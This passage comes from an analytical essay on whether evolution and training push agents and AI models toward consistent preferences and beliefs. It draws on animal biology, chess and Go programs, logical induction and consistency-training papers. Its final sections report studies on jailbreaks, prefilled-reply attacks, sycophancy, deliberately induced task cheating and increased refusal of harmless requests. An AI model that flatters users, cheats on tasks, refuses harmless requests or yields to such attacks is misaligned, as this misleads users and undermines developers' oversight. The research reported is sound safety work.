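| Follows a fixed ranking, with random slips in close choices | Good | Many fail | High |
| Always answers "A" | No preferences to rank | All pass, because they are flat | Zero, if the options stay in the same order |
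| Always pursues the same wrong goal | Perfect | All pass, unless the goal favours worse versions | Zero |

Hägele and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still make scattered mistakes when it answers science questions or tries to achieve the outcome it ranks highest. Hägele and colleagues' results on reasoning are also compatible with those of Ajayi and colleagues, who compared models with reasoning switched on and off, because Hägele and colleagues mainly compared longer and shorter reasoning by the same models.

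Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherent preferences emerge as models grow conflicts with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that larger models do not have more ordered curves. Both could be right about the models they tested. Mazeika and colleagues list models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, and the smallest may have had trouble understanding the questions. Almost all the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested could already tell which version of an outcome was better. Consistency might therefore improve as models learn to understand their options and then level off.

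The two studies also used different tests, so we can't be sure that consistency levels off. To find out, researchers would need to run the seven-step series on the older models. They would also need to test a family of models that differ only in size, because the GPT-5.4 models may also differ in their training.

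## Does selection remove only the inconsistencies it penalises?

Training for accuracy made one forecasting model more consistent in several ways but less consistent about events and their negations. The worm *C. elegans* passes a test of consistency with two foods but not with some odours. One possible explanation for both results is that selection removes an inconsistency only if it lowers the score often enough, and by enough, to be worth removing:

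pressure to remove it = how often it matters × how much it costs each time − the cost of removing it.

If this is right, a very capable agent can keep any inconsistency that its evolution or training never penalised. The main objection is that agents don't learn each task separately. What an agent learns from one task may make it consistent in others, including some it has never faced.

### When a flaw is too cheap to remove

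Suppose an inconsistency matters in one lifetime in 1,000, and an animal it affects leaves 1% fewer offspring. It then reduces the average number of offspring by a fraction of 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, which biologists call the selection coefficient.

Chance can outweigh selection this weak. A fire or a hard frost kills some animals and spares others regardless of their genes, and in a small population this luck can make a gene common or wipe it out. A common rule of thumb is that chance dominates when the selection coefficient is below 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that breed. If *N* is 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005, five times the coefficient here.

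A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a new mutation will eventually spread through a whole population. The table uses it to compare a mutation that removes the flaw with one that makes no difference to the animal.

| Effective population size | Chance of spreading, compared with a mutation that makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.02 times |
| 10,000 | 1.2 times |
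| 100,000 | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 40 times |

A population of a million would probably lose the flaw eventually if the right mutation kept arising. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that removes the flaw is only slightly more likely to spread than one that makes no difference, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance.

Removing a flaw can reduce fitness more than the flaw itself does. Brennan and Lo point out that attention, memory and planning use biological resources, which limits how much intelligence selection can produce. Suppose an animal needs extra brain tissue to avoid the inconsistency, and this tissue reduces its offspring by one ten-thousandth. Removing the flaw then has a net effect of 0.00001 − 0.0001 = −0.00009. Selection therefore favours keeping the flaw, strongly enough to outweigh chance in a population of 10,000.

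### Randomness in training

Training a model is also partly random, even though it involves no population. The training program calculates each step from a small batch of examples, and the slope for one batch differs from the average. Suppose correcting an inconsistency would move a parameter by an average of 0.00001 per step, while the differences between batches move it by about 0.01 in a random direction. After *n* steps, the steady movement adds up to 0.00001*n*, but the random movements partly cancel and add up to only about 0.01√*n*. The steady movement becomes larger after a million steps.

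With batches 100 times as large, the random movements would be a tenth of the size, and the steady movement would overtake them after 10,000 steps. Larger batches therefore help in much the same way as larger populations. (This is a simplification, because in real training the loss also pulls a parameter back if it drifts far enough to spoil the model's other answers.)

If the situation never occurs in training, the steady movement is zero and larger batches don't help.

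### Who is looking for the flaw?

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. The first, described in the first section, is a process strong enough to produce a capable agent but sure to overlook some form of incoherence. He adds that the agent's own reasoning must also tolerate the incoherence, or the agent will remove it later. The second is incoherence that does the agent no damage at all, so removing it isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power.

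The flaw in the evolutionary example is between these cases, since it does some damage but too rarely for selection to respond. This could change quickly if another animal learned to exploit the flaw. If it reduced the number of offspring by 1% in every lifetime, instead of in one lifetime in 1,000, the selection coefficient would be 0.01, which is 200 times the threshold for a population of 10,000.

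The pressure to be consistent is strongest where somebody is likely to look for weaknesses. *Agency and Coherence* points out that most machine-learning models train alone and so face a weaker pressure, though even this can build up over enough training.

A reader's comment on the essay gives an example in which speed can matter more than consistency. One agent never makes a mistake and takes 1 unit of time per step. Another is incoherent on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units. If they race and a single mistake loses, the faster agent wins whenever it makes no mistakes. Its chance of making none over 68 steps is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%, so it is the favourite in any race up to that length. The commenter notes that the argument no longer applies once a coherent agent can exploit the other's mistakes.

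### Rules that work at home

An animal's decision rules can also fail because its environment has changed. In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, Houston and colleagues say that several rules may work well in the environment where they evolved, but some may work very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. They illustrate this with a debate about whether animals maximise their gains or follow the matching law. An animal that follows the matching law divides its time between two food sources in proportion to how much it gets from each, so both give it the same amount of food per second spent there.

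Suppose one feeder drops a pellet every 20 seconds, and the pellets stay there until an animal takes them. A second feeder gives one pellet for every 10 seconds that the animal spends pressing a lever. Over 100 seconds, the animal does best by staying at the lever and visiting the first feeder for one second after each drop. It then gets 9.5 pellets from the lever and 5 from the other feeder, or 14.5 in total. But suppose it always shifts its time towards the feeder that has given it more pellets per second spent there. It will shift towards the first feeder until it spends 50 seconds at each and gets 5 pellets from each, or 10 in total.

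Moving towards the place that provides more food is a sensible rule wherever an animal gets more by staying longer. The rule fails here because waiting at the first feeder doesn't produce extra pellets.

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues explain several human and animal biases this way. For example, people tend to think that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again, even when the chances don't depend on the previous shot. Fruit and insects often occur in clusters, so an animal that finds one has good reason to expect another nearby. People may have inherited a general expectation of streaks, which misleads them about basketball.

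Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that some biases may have simpler causes. Mistakes may reduce fitness too little for selection to correct them, or the way brains work may prevent the correction. If their own explanation is right, many biases should be strongest in species from rapidly changing environments, such as animals that depend on patches of ripe fruit, and weaker in grazers. Existing comparisons between species don't settle whether this is true. Honeybees and starlings respond differently to a reward if they are used to a better or worse one, but researchers haven't found this effect in goldfish, toads or pigeons. The difference could be due to how these species live or to the nervous systems they inherited.

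### Chess, Go and reversed facts

AI systems can be superhuman at a game and still rate its positions inconsistently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The paper compared the program's ratings of positions that should have the same value, such as those before and after a player's only legal move, which can't change who ought to win.

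| Two positions that should get the same rating | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, before and after turning or reflecting it | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move the program recommends | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Before and after the players swap sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

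The boards without pawns were random arrangements, and the other positions came from a database of games. Positions without pawns are rare in master-level games, so the higher failure rate in the first row may reflect a lack of practice. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Fluri and colleagues turned or reflected each board without pawns in seven ways and recorded the largest difference, which gave the program more chances to fail.

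Large contradictions were rare but could lose games. In a position from one master-level game, the chess program rated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended. Letting it examine eight times as many positions before each rating cut the number of failures to between a third and about a seventh of what it had been. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. These figures are from 2023 and describe one chess program with limited computing time, so we can't infer from them how often current programs fail.

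Fluri and colleagues also mention that researchers have beaten strong Go programs with simple strategies designed against them. The researchers found some of these strategies by training an opponent against the program, and others by comparing the program's play on boards that looked equivalent. A program that learns by playing against itself gets little practice against strategies it never uses. The resulting weakness does no harm until someone else finds it, and the program may then lose to an opponent that would do badly against ordinary players.

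Language models have a similar weakness with facts. A model that learns "A is B" in training often fails to learn "B is A". For example, it may learn to complete "The inventor of the folding kite was" with "Ana Ruiz", but not "Ana Ruiz invented" with "the folding kite". A model predicts each word from the words before it, so if the training text always mentions the kite first, training penalises the model for failing to predict the name from the kite, but not for failing to predict the kite from the name. If we treat the model's answers as beliefs about the world, they are inconsistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list this kind of incomplete logical generalisation among the failures that persist even in the largest language models.

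### One model for many tasks

These cases show that inconsistencies can survive selection, but an agent may still avoid many others without having been penalised for them. Suppose an agent has to estimate the straight-line distances between 50 towns. It could store a separate figure for each of the 1,225 pairs, or it could store two coordinates for each town, 100 numbers in all, and calculate the distances.

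An agent that stores the distance between each pair of towns separately might believe that A is 10 km from B and B is 10 km from C, but that A is 30 km from C, which is impossible. If it stores each town's coordinates instead, it can't make this mistake, even about towns it has never had to compare. Some coordinates may be wrong, but all the distances will fit a single map. Here the agent saves memory by being consistent, so selection can favour consistency even if contradictions do no harm.

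*Agency and Coherence* quotes a related argument from Yudkowsky. Each step in a long calculation only has to follow simple rules, and the result is still true of the numbers even though nothing in the mathematician's mind checks the whole calculation against every number. He thinks that training an agent not to make wasteful trades can similarly make its separate choices fit together.

This seems plausible if the choices draw on the same knowledge. The delivery robot in an earlier section made consistent choices when it gave each parcel a single score, but not when it learned about each pair separately. The reversed facts show that training doesn't always produce shared knowledge, even when sharing would save memory.

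Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents of a certain kind must have learned an accurate model of their environment. Their theorem applies if three conditions hold:

- The agent can see the full state of its environment, and what happens next depends only on that state and on what the agent does.
- The agent can be given many different goals, including ones that take several steps.
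- The agent's performance on each of these goals is within some limit of the best possible.

The theorem covers any agent that does well enough on enough goals, without assuming that the agent is rational or was trained in a particular way. The better the agent does, or the more complex its goals, the more accurate its model must be. Richens and colleagues also give algorithms for extracting the model from the agent's choices.

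Suppose a button opens a door 70% of the time. We ask an agent to press it ten times, but first to bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times or at most *k* times. An agent that is good at this will bet on "more than" when *k* is 6 (a 65% chance) and "at most" when *k* is 7 (a 62% chance). From where it switches, we can tell that it treats the probability as about 0.7, even if it has never stated a figure.

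This supports the idea that an agent with many goals needs knowledge it can use for all of them, just as an animal might use one sense of water level for both drinking and spawning. But the theorem still allows some inconsistency. It covers only what the agent knows, so the agent's preferences could still form a cycle. It also allows small errors, so an agent's choices could imply a probability of 0.68 for an event when it pursues one goal and 0.72 for the same event when it pursues another, with both close enough to satisfy the theorem.

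The theorem also doesn't require the agent to store its knowledge in one place. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy it, because anyone could work out a model of the environment from the table. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent already does well on a wide range of goals, so it doesn't show whether training on some goals will make an agent good at others. The theorem wouldn't apply to a Go program that loses to an odd strategy if beating that strategy were one of the goals.

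Practice on one task can make a model more consistent in ways that the training didn't reward. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tested models on three rewordings of each mathematics problem, with 16 attempts at each rewording. Qwen3-4B solved all three versions of 26% of the problems before its later training, 58% after an intermediate stage and 84% at the end. Of the problems it could solve in at least one version, it failed another version of 51% at first and 6% at the end. A larger Qwen model improved by a similar amount. A third model, DSMath-7B, solved all three versions of 5% of the problems at first and 21% after the intermediate training, but reinforcement learning then left it at 20%.

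Much of the improvement may come from being right more often, since a model that gets every problem right also gets every rewording right.

### Agents that look for their own mistakes

As Omohundro argued, an agent that can change itself could also remove inconsistencies that its training overlooked. But it can't check every combination of its beliefs, because the number of combinations grows too fast as the number of beliefs increases.

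This problem is clearest in mathematics, where an agent could in principle work out every answer but never has the time. Yudkowsky expected that some theory of uncertainty about logic would describe a standard that agents with limited computing power could meet. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one, called logical induction.

A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a price between $0 and $1, which serves as its credence. A ticket on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a separate program proves more theorems and the inductor revises its prices. It works like this:

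1. Imagine a trader for every trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. More of them join the market each day.
2. Each trader has a limited budget, so a bad strategy can't keep losing money and distorting the prices.
3. The inductor adds up the trades they would make and looks for prices at which these trades, taken together, make almost no profit whatever turns out to be true.

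As a result, no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices of a statement and its negation kept adding up to $1.10, a trader could make ten cents per trade indefinitely. The inductor must therefore eventually stop making errors that a trader can find quickly enough, and in the limit its prices obey the probability axioms.

This result is about the long run, so the prices may be incoherent on any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It also depends on having every efficient strategy in the market. If we removed every trader able to profit when the prices of a statement and its negation don't add up to $1, nothing would force them to add up. Real agents meet only a few of the possible traders, and those traders determine which inconsistencies the agents have to correct.

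### Does consistency training spread?

Developers can act as a trader by penalising one kind of inconsistency and then testing the model for others. Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of responses as well as single ones, for example giving 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they contradict each other. They accept that ordinary training could make a model consistent if its data covered enough cases, but they think developers have nearly run out of easily available data while the inconsistencies remain.

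They also suggest, without testing it, that training a model to be consistent in some ways could make it consistent in others, just as models trained to follow some instructions learn to follow new ones.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore irrelevant parts of a request. A sycophantic model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, and a jailbreak is a wording that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They paired plain requests with versions that added a user's opinion or jailbreak wording. One method trained the model to give the same response to both versions, and the other trained its internal calculations to be similar for both.

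Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to match responses reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against it from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. The tests included some jailbreaks that weren't in the training data, so the model probably learned more than specific wordings. But removing the inconsistency this way also made it refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful.

The researchers also tested whether each method improved what the other measured, using the smaller Gemma 3 4B. Matching the responses made the internal calculations less alike, and matching the calculations barely improved the response-matching score. Each method removed only the difference it penalised, though both made the model less sycophantic.

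In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the benefits spread. They trained each copy of Gemma-3-27B-IT for consistency on one problem and tested it on four. Lower figures are better throughout.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefilled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
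| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy figures are relative to the original model, and the jailbreak figures are the share of attacks that succeed. Frustration is scored out of 10, based on how distressed the model's replies sound when a user keeps rejecting its answers. In the last test, an attacker writes the start of a compliant reply for the model to continue, and the figure is the resulting increase in the share of harmful requests the model answers.

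Training on one problem also affected others, sometimes for the worse. Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and nearly eliminated frustration, but training on frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the frustration training taught the model to stay calm and keep helping, which is good when a user is impatient but bad when a request is dangerous. They conclude that training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction.

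A general gain in consistency does not easily explain all of these results. The model trained on jailbreaks did no better on the jailbreak test (0.51 compared with 0.49), although it improved on the other three. It may have learned a different way of responding that happened to help on those three. The table also covers only one original model, and the model in the sycophancy row was trained with a different method from the other two.

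Consistency training can even strengthen a fault if the model already shows it consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given bad habits. With the five methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers, cheating on tasks fell in 63% of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. The method that matches internal calculations reduced cheating by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19 points.

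Africa and Mani suggest that this is because the cheating took many forms, while the sycophantic replies nearly all followed the same pattern of agreement and praise. Training that penalises inconsistency between answers has little to correct in a model that always flatters. Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing examples in which the model already behaved well when given the plain request.

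Some of the benefit may not come from consistency. When Africa and Mani trained models on one self-generated answer per question, without comparing or selecting answers, cheating still fell by 7 percentage points on average.

These experiments mostly test whether a model ignores irrelevant wording or keeps a bad habit. A model could pass such tests and still give probabilities that violate the axioms or have preferences that form a cycle. To test the claim more closely, researchers could train copies of one model to follow a single consistency rule, such as that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and then measure whether those copies also handled implications and conditional probabilities more consistently and had fewer preference cycles. They would need to train other copies on the same questions without the consistency penalty to find out how much of any improvement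 came from the extra practice.
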